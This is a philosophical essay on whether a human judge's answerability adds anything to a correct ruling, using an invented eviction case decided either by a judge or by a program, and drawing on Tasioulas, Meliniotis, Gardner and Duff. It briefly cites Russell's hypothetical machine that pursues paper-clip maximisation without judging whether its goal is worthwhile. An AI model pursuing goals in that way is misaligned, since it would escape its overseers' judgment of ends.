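# Justice as Judgment or as Processing: What Human Responsibility for a Decision Contributes

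## Judging, processing and the meanings of responsibility

Adjudication means making a binding decision on a dispute or charge between parties by applying legal standards. Judges do most of it, though juries, tribunals, arbitrators and some government officials adjudicate too. People disagree about what makes such a decision good. Some consider only its results, meaning whether the ruling is legally correct and its expense, delay and effect on public trust. Others hold that a ruling is also a judgment somebody makes, and that the losing party has a claim to a decider who can explain it and will stand behind it. There was little need to choose between these views while humans wrote every ruling, but software that writes legal judgments has made the choice a practical one. The same disagreement arises over bureaucracies, juries that give no reasons, and courts with many members, where the final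 opinion may match no single judge's view.

In an invented case, a tenant who pays 900 a month in rent has fallen three months behind and owes 2,700. Her landlord asks a court to evict her. Under the housing statute, a court must evict a tenant who owes at least two months' rent on the day of the hearing, unless the landlord's own default caused the arrears. The tenant replies that the boiler failed in November, that she wrote to the landlord and heard nothing, and that she spent part of the rent on electric heaters.

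The judgment is four pages long and gives these reasons. The boiler did fail, and the landlord received the tenant's letter but did nothing. The heaters cost her 400. Without that expense she would still have owed 2,300, which is more than two months' rent. The statutory exception applies only if the arrears would have stayed below two months' rent without the landlord's default, so it cannot help her. She has twenty-eight days to leave, after which bailiffs may remove her.

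The four-page eviction ruling could have been produced in two ways. In the first, a judge heard both sides, considered the case and wrote it. In the second, a program took in the same papers and a recording of the same hearing and generated the same text, word for word, and nobody read it before the order took effect. Suppose the ruling is right and any competent lawyer would agree with it. Either way, the tenant loses her home on the same day and receives the same explanation. Does anyone owe her something that only the judge's version provides?

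Assuming that the ruling is right separates the question from complaints about bad software. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, a study of English construction disputes, warns that a case against machine tribunals based on their current malfunctions "will be a short-lived objection". The second version also has some basis in current practice. When a defendant in an English online claims service admits a debt and asks for time to pay, an algorithm already sets the instalments.

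### What a judge does

The judge in the first version had to decide whether the landlord received the letter, what the heaters cost, and whether the tenant was telling the truth about either. Early writers on automation tended to leave such fact-finding to people. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the American law professor D'Amato (1977) imagined a computer loaded with a jurisdiction's constitutions, statutes and precedents. He thought no computer then in prospect could tell true accounts from false ones, so a jury or similar body would find the facts and an operator would type them in. Some questions mix fact and law, such as whether a driver was negligent, and D'Amato thought a society could choose whether to assign these to the fact-finders or the computer. The tenant's home depends on one such mixed question, whether the landlord's default "caused" the arrears.

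The judge also had to interpret the statute, because "caused" might mean "contributed to" or "made the difference". He chose the second reading, applied it to the figures, and wrote down his reasons. In American appeals, according to *May it Please the Bot* (2020), naming the winner is not enough where the law is ambiguous, because other people need the reasons to know what they may and may not do. Other tenants with broken boilers will read this judgment. Justice Michael Kirby of the High Court of Australia wrote that reasons also need to reflect "the conscientious opinion of the particular judge", and he contrasted them with the templates of stock paragraphs that some tribunals use (Kirby 2007).

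Adjudicators usually give reasons for their decisions, but not always. Juries in common-law countries ordinarily give none. Parties to an English arbitration can agree to do without reasons, and as Meliniotis notes, the courts will generally enforce an award without them.

The judge ended by making an order, which sets the four pages apart from any other legal writing. If the landlord's solicitor had written the same text as an opinion for her client, nobody would have had to move out, whereas bailiffs can enforce a court's order. For Meliniotis, the law may be selective about where a decision comes from because a court that enforces a ruling puts the force of the state behind a finding about people's rights, which is more than holding them to a bargain.

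Processing, by contrast, means turning the facts of a case into a result by a procedure that no one has to understand or endorse as right in that case. D'Amato's machine, for example, would use multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each of many factors is associated with an outcome. Researchers would enter the facts of thousands of past cases and which side won each, and the machine would score a new case by how closely its facts matched those of earlier wins and losses. A score of 0.476 would mean that the plaintiff wins, one of -0.77 that the defendant does, and one near zero that the law is evenly divided. People can also process cases without a computer, as a clerk might with a checklist or a judge might with forty possession claims to finish in a morning.

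### Reasons, causes and rules

A justifying reason counts in favour of a decision, while a cause merely explains why the decision happened. The size of the tenant's debt is a justifying reason for the order against her. If the judge ruled against her because her manner irritated him, his irritation is a cause but does not justify the order, even if the order was correct and the four pages contain only good law.

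Statistical methods make the gap easy to see. D'Amato wanted his researchers to strip irrelevant facts out of the case reports, because otherwise the machine might find that people with a certain number of letters in their names tended to win. Such a pattern could help predict rulings, but no lawyer could cite it in favour of one. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Tasioulas gives an example from image recognition. Researchers trained a system to tell wolves from huskies and discovered that it was relying on whether there was snow in the picture. Its answers may have been overwhelmingly correct, but snow in a picture is not a reason to call the animal a wolf.

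Human judges have the same problem. The American judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted after eleven years on the bench that he waited for a hunch and only then looked for statutes and precedents. As Kancelaria Skarbiec's *First the Hunch, Then the Law* recounts, he distinguished the decision from "the apologia for that decision", meaning the published reasons. A contributor to the Michigan Law Review's *Book Reviews* had met a judge who said he made up his mind how the case ought to go and then looked for "some legal ground to make it stick".

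These confessions are less damaging than they first seem, because a hunch can itself be a response to reasons. A judge who has heard several hundred possession claims may sense at once that 400 spent on heaters cannot account for 2,700 of arrears, and work out the sum afterwards. His written reasons then set out what moved him before he could put it into words. But if his hunch came from the tenant's accent or clothes, the same written reasons would hide the real basis for his decision. The tenant cannot tell from reading them which happened, so on this point she is no better placed with a human judge than with the program, unless she has some ground for trusting the judge.

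A decision conforms to a rule if it matches what the rule requires, while a decider complies with the rule only if the rule is why they decided that way. A judge who tossed a coin and evicted the tenant would have conformed to the housing statute without complying with it. Tasioulas uses the terms this way and applies them to the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who would accept a machine as a judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. This is a test of conformity, and it belongs to what can be called the outcome view, that a way of deciding should be judged only by its results, including cost, delay and effects on trust.

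Tasioulas argues that compliance matters as well, partly because a decision made because the law requires it does not match the law by coincidence. The coin gives no such assurance, since it would have landed the same way had the tenant owed nothing. But a program that gives the right ruling in ten thousand varied cases, and a different ruling whenever the arrears drop below the threshold, is not matching the law by coincidence either. If compliance has a value that such a record cannot supply, that value must be something other than reliability.

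### Senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship, in which the word's meaning changes from one sentence to the next. At least five senses are relevant to the eviction.

| Sense | Meaning | If the judge decides | If the program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
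| Causal | Having helped to bring the result about | The judge, but also the landlord and the bailiffs | The program, and the people who built and installed it |
| Attribution | The decision being yours, an exercise of your own judgment | The judge | No obvious candidate; no one considered her case |
| Answerability | Being the one whom others can properly ask to justify the decision, and who owes a reply | The judge, chiefly through written reasons | No one for this ruling; officials for adopting the system |
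| Liability | Exposure to sanction or compensation for the decision | Usually not the judge | Possibly the supplier or the state, depending on the law |
| Duties of office | Tasks and standards that come with a post | The judge, who must hear both sides and decide by law | Court managers, who must run a sound system |

Causing something is the weakest of these meanings of responsibility. The engineer who failed to turn up in November and the boiler both helped to cause the eviction, but the boiler cannot be held accountable. A judge who signed the order because someone was holding his daughter hostage would also have caused the eviction, but most people would hesitate to call the decision his.

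Someone can also be answerable for a decision without being liable for it. English judges are rarely liable in damages for their rulings, and the courts have long defended this. Meliniotis quotes an 1827 judgment, which held that judges who are free from lawsuits "may be free in thought and independent in judgment". If the ruling against the tenant had been wrong, she could have appealed, but she could hardly have sued the judge for the cost of moving. Meliniotis argues that the judge is still responsible, because someone who signs a decision undertakes to answer for its reasoning and its result. Conversely, an insurer may have to pay for a collapsed ceiling without owing anyone an explanation of why it fell.

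The duties of an office are different again, because they pass from one holder to the next. If the judge retires the following week, a colleague may have to deal with the tenant's request for more time under an order that he did not make and might not have made. A judge can also carry out every duty of the office and still get the case wrong.

In the second version of the case, there are still people to blame or question, because somebody chose the software, somebody tested it, and perhaps a minister signed the contract. They have distal responsibility, which is responsibility for designing or adopting a system rather than for one decision it produces. So the program need not create a responsibility gap in the full sense, meaning a harm or decision for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible. The minister can explain why the courts use the program, but she can only explain why this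 tenant has to leave by reading out the four pages, as anyone else could. Tasioulas bases his case for human judges on that difference.

### Judgment and calculation

Long before computers, people suspected that deciding well takes more than following a procedure. Aristotle gave two grounds for this in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The first is that it takes practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. This ability comes with experience, which is why, he observed, a young person can be a fine mathematician but is unlikely to be wise. The second is equity, which means departing from the letter of a rule when applying it would be unjust. Laws are general and lawmakers cannot foresee everything, so the equitable judge decides as the lawmaker would have done had he known of the case. Suppose the tenant had sent 1,000 the day before the hearing, but the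 bank's computers failed overnight. Under the letter of the statute, she would still owe three months' rent and have to leave. Aristotle's judge would ask whether any sensible legislator intended that result.

However, Aristotle did not generally favor judicial freedom. In the *Rhetoric* he advised that well-made laws should leave judges as little as possible to decide, partly because judges have friends and enemies in the cases before them.

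Kant argued that rules cannot settle every question about their own application. To apply a rule, a person has to recognise that the case falls under it. A second rule might explain how to recognise such cases, but then someone has to apply the second rule, and so on without end. In the tenant's case, the court must decide whether the landlord is in "default" under the statute. A definition might make default a failure to repair within a reasonable time after notice, but the court would then need to know what time is reasonable. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant concluded that at some point a person must simply see that the rule fits. He called this capacity a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions, and he included judges among those who may know every rule and still misapply them. But he excluded equity from the courtroom, calling it "a mute divinity that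 must not be heard" (quoted by Tasioulas), so judges could not use their judgment to correct the law.

Kant's regress is a good argument against the idea that a complete enough rulebook would apply itself, but a weaker argument for human judges. Programs that learn from examples do not need a written rule for each application, and Kant himself held that examples sharpen judgment. His argument cannot settle whether such a program sees that a rule fits or only produces the answer that someone who saw it would give.

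The German sociologist Max Weber moved the contrast from the judge's mind to the organisation around him. His study of bureaucracy, published after his death in 1920, described the modern judge as an automaton that takes in files and fees at the top and delivers a verdict at the bottom, with reasons read mechanically from the code. Lawyers angrily rejected this picture, and Weber suspected this was because bureaucratic justice was coming to resemble it. The legal theorist Hermann Kantorowicz had already described the same kind of judge as a joke. The Michigan Law Review's *Book Reviews* retells how this judge sits at a green baize table with a copy of the civil code, and his only personal equipment is "a perfect thinking machine".

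Weber saw benefits as well as dangers in the automaton. An official who decides without love or hatred treats like cases alike, and people can plan around his decisions. Lawyers use the term formalism for deciding by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy, policy or the justice of the result. On this account, formalism is both an achievement and a loss. Weber also thought that people without property gain little from formal equality before the law and want justice that takes account of how they live. A formalist judge would give the tenant no more of that kind of justice than the program does.

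Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought computers into this discussion. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with it. By 1972 he was also worried about the military's reliance on huge programs that no one understood any longer. With such systems, he wrote in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), "responsibility has altogether evaporated". His father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no author he could imagine in this way. The tenant can read her program's four pages and dispute its reading of "caused", which is more than Weizenbaum's systems allowed.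 But the program also has no author whose thinking she could imagine or question.

Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. In Just Tech's summary, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the book's central distinction is between deciding, which is computation and can be programmed, and choosing, which draws on judgment and can take in emotion. Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions, and may even reach correct ones, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). He was making a claim about what people ought to do. When the computer scientist John McCarthy read the book as denying that machines could reason as powerfully as people, Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a bound on their intelligence.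 He argued that a computer learns about the world so differently from a person that its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs.

Weizenbaum also gave a less permanent reason. He wrote that computers should not be given tasks that demand wisdom because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", a line that Berry (2024) also quotes in *Judging Computation*. The word "now" suggests that engineers might one day find a way. D'Amato challenged Weizenbaum a year later by asking what exactly a legal system loses when it loses a judge's human judgment, and whether "human judgment" might be a polite name for arbitrariness or bias. A judge may, for example, unknowingly favour deferential litigants, a bias nobody would want to preserve.

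The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave the most recent influential account of this contrast in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what present systems do "reckoning", by which he means calculation, often extremely powerful, over representations that have meaning only for us. Judgment, for him, is deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right, takes responsibility for what they say about it, and can tell a representation from the thing it represents, such as a tenant's file from the tenant. He thinks people often merely reckon too, and he leaves open whether a machine could one day judge.

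### What divides the positions

The disagreement over the tenant's case comes down to three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether someone must answer for the decision. A defender of the outcome view can say no, or say that answerability is useful only insofar as it improves rulings. Someone who says yes must still say what answering requires. A minister could publicly defend the eviction well from the four pages, even though the considerations in them had influenced nobody when the order was made.

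Anyone who thinks that someone must also have held the reasons for a decision, in the sense of deciding because of them, has to account for Hutcheson's view that judges decide by hunch, and for juries, which usually give no reasons. If someone must hold the reasons and answer for them, a further question is whether that someone must be human. Meliniotis holds that the law may require this. Smith's account requires commitment and responsibility, and anything that really had them would qualify.

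## The argument that a decider must answer for the decision

The tenant has a correct ruling and four pages of good reasons for it. Anyone who thinks the program has still given her too little has to say what an answerable judge would add. Tasioulas finds the answer in the rule of law, which is surprising because supporters of automated courts appeal to the same ideal. A program does not get tired, take bribes, or rule more harshly on the Monday after a football defeat. If the rule of law means applying the rules consistently, machines might do better than judges.

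Tasioulas deliberately adopts a thinner conception of the rule of law than writers who include democracy, human rights or justice in it, which makes it easy to conclude that machines fall short. His conception is based on eight requirements listed by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Laws should be general, public, prospective rather than retroactive, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and fairly stable. The eighth requirement is congruence, which means that officials should act in line with the law they have announced. The eviction meets this requirement in both versions, at least if the order only has to match the statute.

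Tasioulas thinks these requirements mainly serve rational autonomy, by which he means people's capacity to step back from their desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, reach a judgment and act on it. A tenant who can find out that she will lose her home if she falls two months behind on rent can consider this when deciding whether to buy heaters, even if she thinks the statute is cruel. But her planning is useless if the court then applies some other rule, so officials have to follow the law as published.

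A reliable program would protect a person's ability to plan just as well as a human decider, so the argument needs another step. Tasioulas thinks that fully respecting people's rational autonomy requires a decider who also has it, because such a decider can explain a ruling, can answer for it, and follows the same law that guides the parties. Even a machine that explained its rulings perfectly would not refute the claim about answering for them.

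### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* in which an Athenian compares two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, dash from patient to patient. They learn by trial and error and prescribe what they see fit, without explaining the illness or listening to the patient. The free doctor investigates where the disease came from and talks to the patient and his friends, learning from them as well as teaching them. He prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. The Athenian asks which doctor is better, and his companion Cleinias says the free one is, by far.

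Plato wanted lawmakers to begin each law with a preamble explaining its point, so that citizens would be persuaded as well as commanded. Tasioulas applies the comparison to courts. He likens the slave doctor, who learned by trial and error and by copying free doctors, to a machine learning system trained on a vast number of past cases.

The story is useful because both doctors might prescribe the same drug and cure the same disease, and most of us would still rather see the free one. But it is not a clean example of answerability, because the free doctor listens, explains, teaches and asks for consent, and any of these could account for our preference. Consent has no part in the tenant's case, since nobody asks her to agree to her eviction, whoever decides it. The Athenian also remarks that the curt method leaves the patient more hostile, a bad result that the outcome view can count. And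 the slave doctor is a person, so a patient's master could demand that he justify a prescription, and he could try. Tasioulas recognises that the slave doctor has a capacity he does not use or respect, whereas the machine has no such capacity.

### Three commitments

Tasioulas separates answering for a decision from explaining it by considering an older kind of program, the expert system, which applies rules that its makers can state in ordinary language. If such a program evicted the tenant, the statutory rule would actually have produced the result, and anyone could read how. He argues that the decision would still lack three commitments that a judge makes and the program cannot.

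The judge commits himself to the law as a set of standards that give him and the parties reasons to act. He also commits himself to deciding as the law requires, both in general and in each case before him. Finally, he commits himself to the ruling that, on a proper reading of "caused", the tenant must leave. He could have withheld any of these commitments by turning down the job, bending the statute for a sympathetic tenant, or concluding that "caused" means "contributed to". Because he can weigh such options and choose one, he can take responsibility for the ruling. The tenant and the public in whose name he acts can then ask him to answer for it.

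An expert system cannot stand back and consider whether to support the legal system at all. Tasioulas doubts that greater intelligence would change this. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a very capable machine whose ultimate goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would be brilliant at finding means to that goal but would not assess whether the goal was worth pursuing. This does not rule out a machine that could assess its own goals, and Tasioulas limits his claim to the technology we know and the sort that Russell and others anticipate. Meliniotis, writing after chatbots could argue both sides of a legal question fluently, still denies that they commit themselves to anything, because they do not believe the reasons they give.

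Tasioulas holds that having a decider who must answer for the decision is valuable in itself. His evidence is that we see this value even when we strongly disagree with the ruling. A litigant who has lost may be glad that the judge acted on his own understanding of the law and took responsibility for the result. Tasioulas thinks this is part of why people with poor prospects still want their day in court. But they may also hope for a lucky win or want the other side to hear their story, so their wish is weak evidence for the value of answerability in particular.

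Tasioulas has a more telling example from the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who has worked with criminal offenders. She reports that they prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when they know that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, who wrote a book about noise (unwanted variation between decisions in like cases), regard this sort of feeling mainly as an obstacle to introducing better methods. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something real. They feel respected when a fellow human being who can answer for the decision judges what they did and what they say about it. Their preference cannot prove him right, since people can want things that are not worth having. But it does not rest on a mistake about accuracy, because they accept that a human might make more errors, even though those errors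 could harm them.

### Explaining oneself

Tasioulas says that judges can take responsibility, and John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gave an influential account of what this ability consists of. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, he distinguishes two meanings of the word. Consequential responsibility is close to liability, and means having to bear the unwelcome results of a wrong. Basic responsibility is the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, by offering justifications or excuses for what one did. Any sensible person would rather avoid consequential responsibility, but Gardner argues that rational beings want to have basic responsibility and to show that they have it.

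Gardner's main example comes from English murder cases in the early 1990s, in which women had killed men who abused them. Some of these women could have had the crime reduced to manslaughter by pleading diminished responsibility, using psychiatric evidence that years of abuse had damaged them. Their campaigners wanted them to plead provocation instead, although it was harder to establish and would also have led to manslaughter. A woman who pleaded provocation had to give reasons for her anger and argue that it was reasonable. A plea of diminished responsibility explained the killing by her mental state and left her reasons out. Gardner concludes that the women wanted both to avoid the murder conviction and to be taken seriously as people who could account for themselves.

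Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, says that people who cite mere causes in place of reasons explain themselves away. Someone who says that the wind blew him sideways explains his movement only as he might explain a fridge's. A judge would do the same if he attributed his ruling to having skipped lunch. An engineer's account of how a program's internal settings led to its output may be complete, but it too gives causes rather than reasons.

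Basic responsibility also involves acting for certain reasons and later being able to account for the act with those same reasons, without inventing new ones. People do invent reasons, and the judges who admitted to deciding by hunch may have done so often. Gardner takes the general habit of rationalising as a sign of how badly people want to be responsible. That reading is charitable, but it does not help a tenant whose judge was really moved by dislike of her accent. Basic responsibility does not guarantee good answers either, since a person's account must be intelligible but may not be acceptable.

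Gardner thinks that courts exist partly so that people can give these public explanations, and that even a society without sentences or civil remedies should hesitate to abolish trials. He was writing about the people who appear before a court, but his account extends easily to the judge, who is also a rational being and publishes reasons. However, on this account, explaining oneself is valuable mainly to the person who does it. That gives the judge an interest in answering for his ruling, but leaves open what the tenant gains from hearing him do so.

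Tasioulas and Gardner also differ somewhat over whom a judge answers to. Tasioulas thinks that a judge's answerability to the person affected is direct and personal. Gardner insists that an account given in open court is, at the deepest level, addressed to the world at large, and that it succeeds if the reasons are good, whether or not they persuade anyone in the room. Gardner's *Relations of Responsibility* (2011) narrows the gap. It argues that a person cannot owe someone an ability but can owe them its use. So the judge's ability to explain the eviction does not depend on the tenant, although she may have a right that he exercise it for her. She would need grounds for that right, such as the duties of his office, because Gardner also calls the "cult of 'accountability'" a plague and thinks that people often demand explanations they are not entitled to.

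### Calling someone to account

Gardner made that concession in reply to Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law at Stirling, who holds that to be responsible is always to be responsible to another party. On Duff's view, a criminal trial calls a member of the community to answer a charge of wrongdoing, and finding out what happened is only part of its purpose.

Duff (2023), in *What's so special about the criminal trial?*, considers a guilty man whom a court convicts after telling him the charge too late, giving him no time to prepare and providing no lawyer. Someone who sees trials only as a way of reaching accurate verdicts must say that the conviction does not wrong him, because fair procedures protect people from mistaken convictions and his was not mistaken. On this view, the guilty have procedural rights only because the innocent need them. Duff finds this hard to accept, and many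 readers will agree.

Duff supports the point with the law on defendants who, after the alleged crime, become too mentally ill to follow a trial. A jury may still examine the evidence and find that such a person did the act, and the court may then send him to hospital, but it may not convict him. If truth were all that mattered, this distinction would make little sense. Duff's explanation is that a court that convicts someone also asserts that he had a chance to answer the charge and failed to clear himself, which is false of someone who could not answer or was not allowed to.

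Duff's account places duties on whoever calls a defendant to account. In *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, Duff (2018) argues that if I hold you responsible, I must treat you with respect, attend seriously to your answer and be ready to answer to you in turn. In a trial, these duties fall on the political community that the court represents, rather than on the court itself. The main example in *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility* (Duff 2024) is the prosecution of people who have suffered serious social injustice. A community that has neglected or mistreated them can call them to account only if it is ready to answer for what it did. Duff suggests that entrapment should bar a trial for a similar reason: the state cannot hold someone to account for a crime that its own agents induced.

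In these examples the state answers for how it treated the defendant, not for the judge's reasoning. A minister, a public inquiry or a higher court could give that answer. So Duff's account requires an answerable community but leaves open whether the individual judge must answer for the ruling. The duty to attend to the defendant's answer is harder to meet with a machine. The program's four pages address every point the tenant made, but no person had considered what she said. If taking in a recording does not count as attending to someone, the court has failed in one of the duties Duff describes. His theory concerns crime, however, and nobody has accused the tenant of a public wrong. Applying it to her case is an extension, but a plausible one, because a civil claim also calls on someone to respond.

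### A condition for enforcement

Tasioulas treats answerability as a value that other considerations might outweigh. Meliniotis goes further, arguing that a ruling without a responsible human author does not deserve enforcement, however accurate it is.

He separates the virtues of an excellent judge from the conditions that any lawful decision must meet. Wisdom, empathy, moral imagination and commercial realism are virtues, and a decision can bind the parties without them. But it must have a responsible human author, who can own the result as their judgment and answer for it. The courts must also retain supervision of the process, so that a judge who enforces the result is enforcing a legal decision rather than rubber-stamping an output.

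Meliniotis draws the idea of authorship from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges in hard cases must interpret the law constructively, looking for a reading that fits the community's past practice and shows it in the best moral light. The tenant's judge might ask whether the exception for a landlord's default makes more sense as a penalty for bad landlords or as protection for tenants whom the default pushed over the threshold. As Meliniotis reads Dworkin, the authority of the answer depends on a person who can say in good faith that it is their best judgment of what justice requires, given the law and the facts. This sincerity is part of what entitles the state to impose the result on the loser. Meliniotis denies that a chatbot could be sincere in this way, even if it produced the same words.

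Meliniotis then tests the condition against English law. In his example, two construction firms agree that an autonomous AI system will decide any dispute between them. The system orders one firm to pay a large sum, that firm refuses, and the other goes to court. No reported case appears to have settled what should happen next, so he considers three arguments the winner might make.

| What the winner might call the output | Why it might work | Meliniotis's reply |
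|---|---|---|
| An arbitrator's award or adjudicator's decision | Courts readily enforce both | The Arbitration Act 1996 treats an arbitrator's authority as personal, and case law says that an adjudicator's work needs a person |
| An expert's determination | The named expert can be a firm of accountants, so it need not be an individual | In every reported case, people exercised professional judgment behind the firm's name |
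| A term of the contract | Firms already bind themselves to figures that no tribunal chose, such as the Bank of England's base rate | The base rate is a fact that feeds into an agreed formula, whereas the system decides who is right |

He thinks the contract argument is the strongest. He concedes that if the firms read the system's output and then agree to settle on those terms, the court should enforce the settlement, because people have accepted a result they could see. But he objects to a promise to accept whatever the system produces.

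Meliniotis requires little of a decision's human author, and even an arbitrator who gives no reasons can count as one. He keeps the requirement weak on purpose, because some critics argue that human judges are opaque too and often make up their reasons afterwards. He can reply that, for the law's purposes, a decision need only come from a person whom others can treat as responsible. But a weak requirement also gives the losing party less. A firm that receives an unexplained award knows that a person is responsible for it but may never find out why that person ruled as they did.

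Juries raise a similar difficulty for Tasioulas. Kristina Stern, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, thinks he has put into words what many judges already feel about their work. But her *Commentary on John Tasioulas* points out that people accept jury verdicts even though juries explain nothing and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. She suggests that the trouble with automated decisions may instead be that they completely lack the human and moral framework we associate with justice. If she is right, the decider's capacity for commitment matters more than whether anyone can get an explanation from them.

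The condition is also limited as a statement of law. Meliniotis asks what private parties can arrange for themselves, and he accepts that legislation could change the position. If Parliament passed an act putting the program in charge of evictions, bailiffs would enforce its orders. His claim about the tenant would then become a moral one, that the state ought not to use force against her on the basis of a decision that no person made. English practice is already somewhat mixed. In the online claims service, an algorithm sets the instalments on an admitted debt, but anyone unhappy with the result can ask a judge to reconsider it.

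### The people behind the system

One objection is that the program's designers and the officials who adopted it already answer for it. Tasioulas calls this point "vitally important" and accepts that humans remain responsible, but he replies that this distal responsibility is of a different kind from a judge's. Designers and officials owe an account to everyone the system affects, as a group, and they often could not have predicted what it would do in a particular case. The judge, by contrast, made the decision about this tenant and stands behind it. Meliniotis is blunter and calls it a legal fiction to attribute the program's ruling to its developer.

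But Tasioulas's reply does not separate whom the answer is for from who made the decision. The ministry could address the first by having an officer study the tenant's file after the ruling, meet her and defend the result. She would have a direct and personal answer. The officer still would not have made the decision, and if he came to disagree with it, he could only say so and refer her to an appeal. Tasioulas needs to hold that she has reason to want the answer from the person who decided. His account of commitment supports this, since only that person settled on the ruling when he could have chosen another. It is less clear whether this matters much to the tenant once a well-informed officer has answered all her questions.

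### Answering as a means to good rulings

Volokh accepts that judges' oaths, their sense of personal responsibility and the scrutiny of their integrity before appointment are valuable, but he regards them all as means to results that are fair, sound and efficiently produced. If a machine writes opinions that better persuade us of their fairness, and does so faster and more cheaply than a judge, he thinks that should be enough.

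Tasioulas replies that we often have reasons to reach a result in a certain way as well as reasons to reach it. Someone choosing a life partner wants to choose well but also wants the choice to be her own, even if her parents or a government data analyst would choose better. He thinks the outcome view is so plainly wrong that he sets it aside with little argument.

For anyone who shares the intuition, the example refutes the view that how people reach a decision never matters in itself. It applies less well to the tenant, because the eviction is not her choice in either version. Duff's guilty man is closer to her situation, since the result is correct and he still seems to have been wronged. But the court denied him the chance to take part, which a program could offer. Tasioulas must therefore rely on the disappointed litigant who values an answerable judge. Volokh could explain her reaction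 differently: people have learned to treat personal responsibility as a sign of careful work, and they keep doing so when they no longer need the sign. Neither explanation is obviously better, so this objection weakens the argument more than the one about designers does. A reader who feels no loss in the tenant's case when the ruling is certain to be right will find no argument here that compels them to feel one.

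### Applying a law one rejects

Suppose a different judge hears the tenant's case. She believes nobody should lose a home over three months' rent and thinks the statute is a disgrace, but she orders the eviction anyway. It seems odd to praise her for standing behind a decision she thinks is unjust, and one might say she has only processed the case.

Tasioulas does not discuss this judge, but his three commitments suggest a reply. She can be committed to the legal system without approving of every law in it. She may think, for example, that if judges ignored the statutes they disliked, neither tenants nor landlords could plan their lives. On the thin conception, this reason holds whatever the statute's merits. She is committed to the ruling as what the law requires, and she believes the law does require it. If the tenant asks her why she ruled as she did, she can honestly answer that the statute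 requires it and that she has reasons for applying statutes she would have voted against. Her account is intelligible, which is all that Gardner's standard requires. In one respect she is a better example than a judge who likes the statute, because she had to consider whether to resign or refuse and decided to do neither.

Dworkin's idea of authorship fits her less well. It would require her to say in good faith that the eviction is her best judgment of what justice requires, and she could say so only by relying heavily on the qualification "given the law." Meliniotis's condition that a person must own the ruling is easier to defend if it doesn't depend on Dworkin's idea.

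Some laws are too unjust for the reply to work. Tasioulas accepts that when the law is grossly unjust, the value of judge and citizen following it together may shrink or disappear, and the same presumably applies to answerability. A judge who cares only about his salary poses a different problem, because he has not committed himself to the law at all. Tasioulas can still call him answerable, since he bases answerability on the capacity to make commitments, though the judge would have a poor answer to give. But then litigants can count only on a decider who is able to care about the law, whether or not he does.

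### How much it weighs

Tasioulas leaves open how much weight answerability carries and how far more accurate rulings could outweigh it, calling these "further questions". He agrees that his argument is not a general case against machine judges, whose advantages in consistency, speed and cost also count. He expects the balance to vary with the area of law, the values at stake, the money available and the wider institutions and culture. A machine might replace the judge in some areas and work with the judge in others.

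The advantages could be large. He cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that found only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. A tenant who has waited six years for a hearing about her boiler also has no one yet who must answer for a decision in her case.

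Tasioulas also considers the objection that he has compared real machines with ideal judges. He grants that judges' minds can be opaque, that their published reasons can be rationalisations, and that institutions can make it hard to hold them to account. How often this happens is an empirical question. He replies that human judging still has some value because judges could do better, and people can reasonably hope for this from a judge but not from a machine. It is hard to say how many wrongful evictions that hope would be worth, and Tasioulas leaves the question to be settled one proposal at a time. It does not arise for Meliniotis, who treats human authorship as a requirement that no gain in accuracy can override.

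## The argument from respect and equality between judge and judged

A judge could explain his ruling to the tenant, answer every question she had, and still look down on her. Answerability requires him to account for the ruling, but it doesn't settle how he should regard her or whether he should be someone who could end up in her place. Critics of machine judges make three arguments about these matters, which are easy to confuse because all of them favour a human judge. One depends on the judge grasping what the ruling will do to this particular person, another on his being subject to the law as she is, and the third on his having a conscience, feelings and a life of his own.

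### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka discusses grave decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor choosing a treatment. In her view, someone who faces life in prison, or an insurer's refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decider who appreciates what is at stake in their life. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision.

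She bases the claim on recognition respect, which means treating someone in a way that gives proper weight to the fact that they are a person. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the term in 1977 to distinguish it from the esteem people earn by their character or achievements. A judge may have a low opinion of a man who defrauded pensioners and still owe him recognition respect, because nobody has to earn it.

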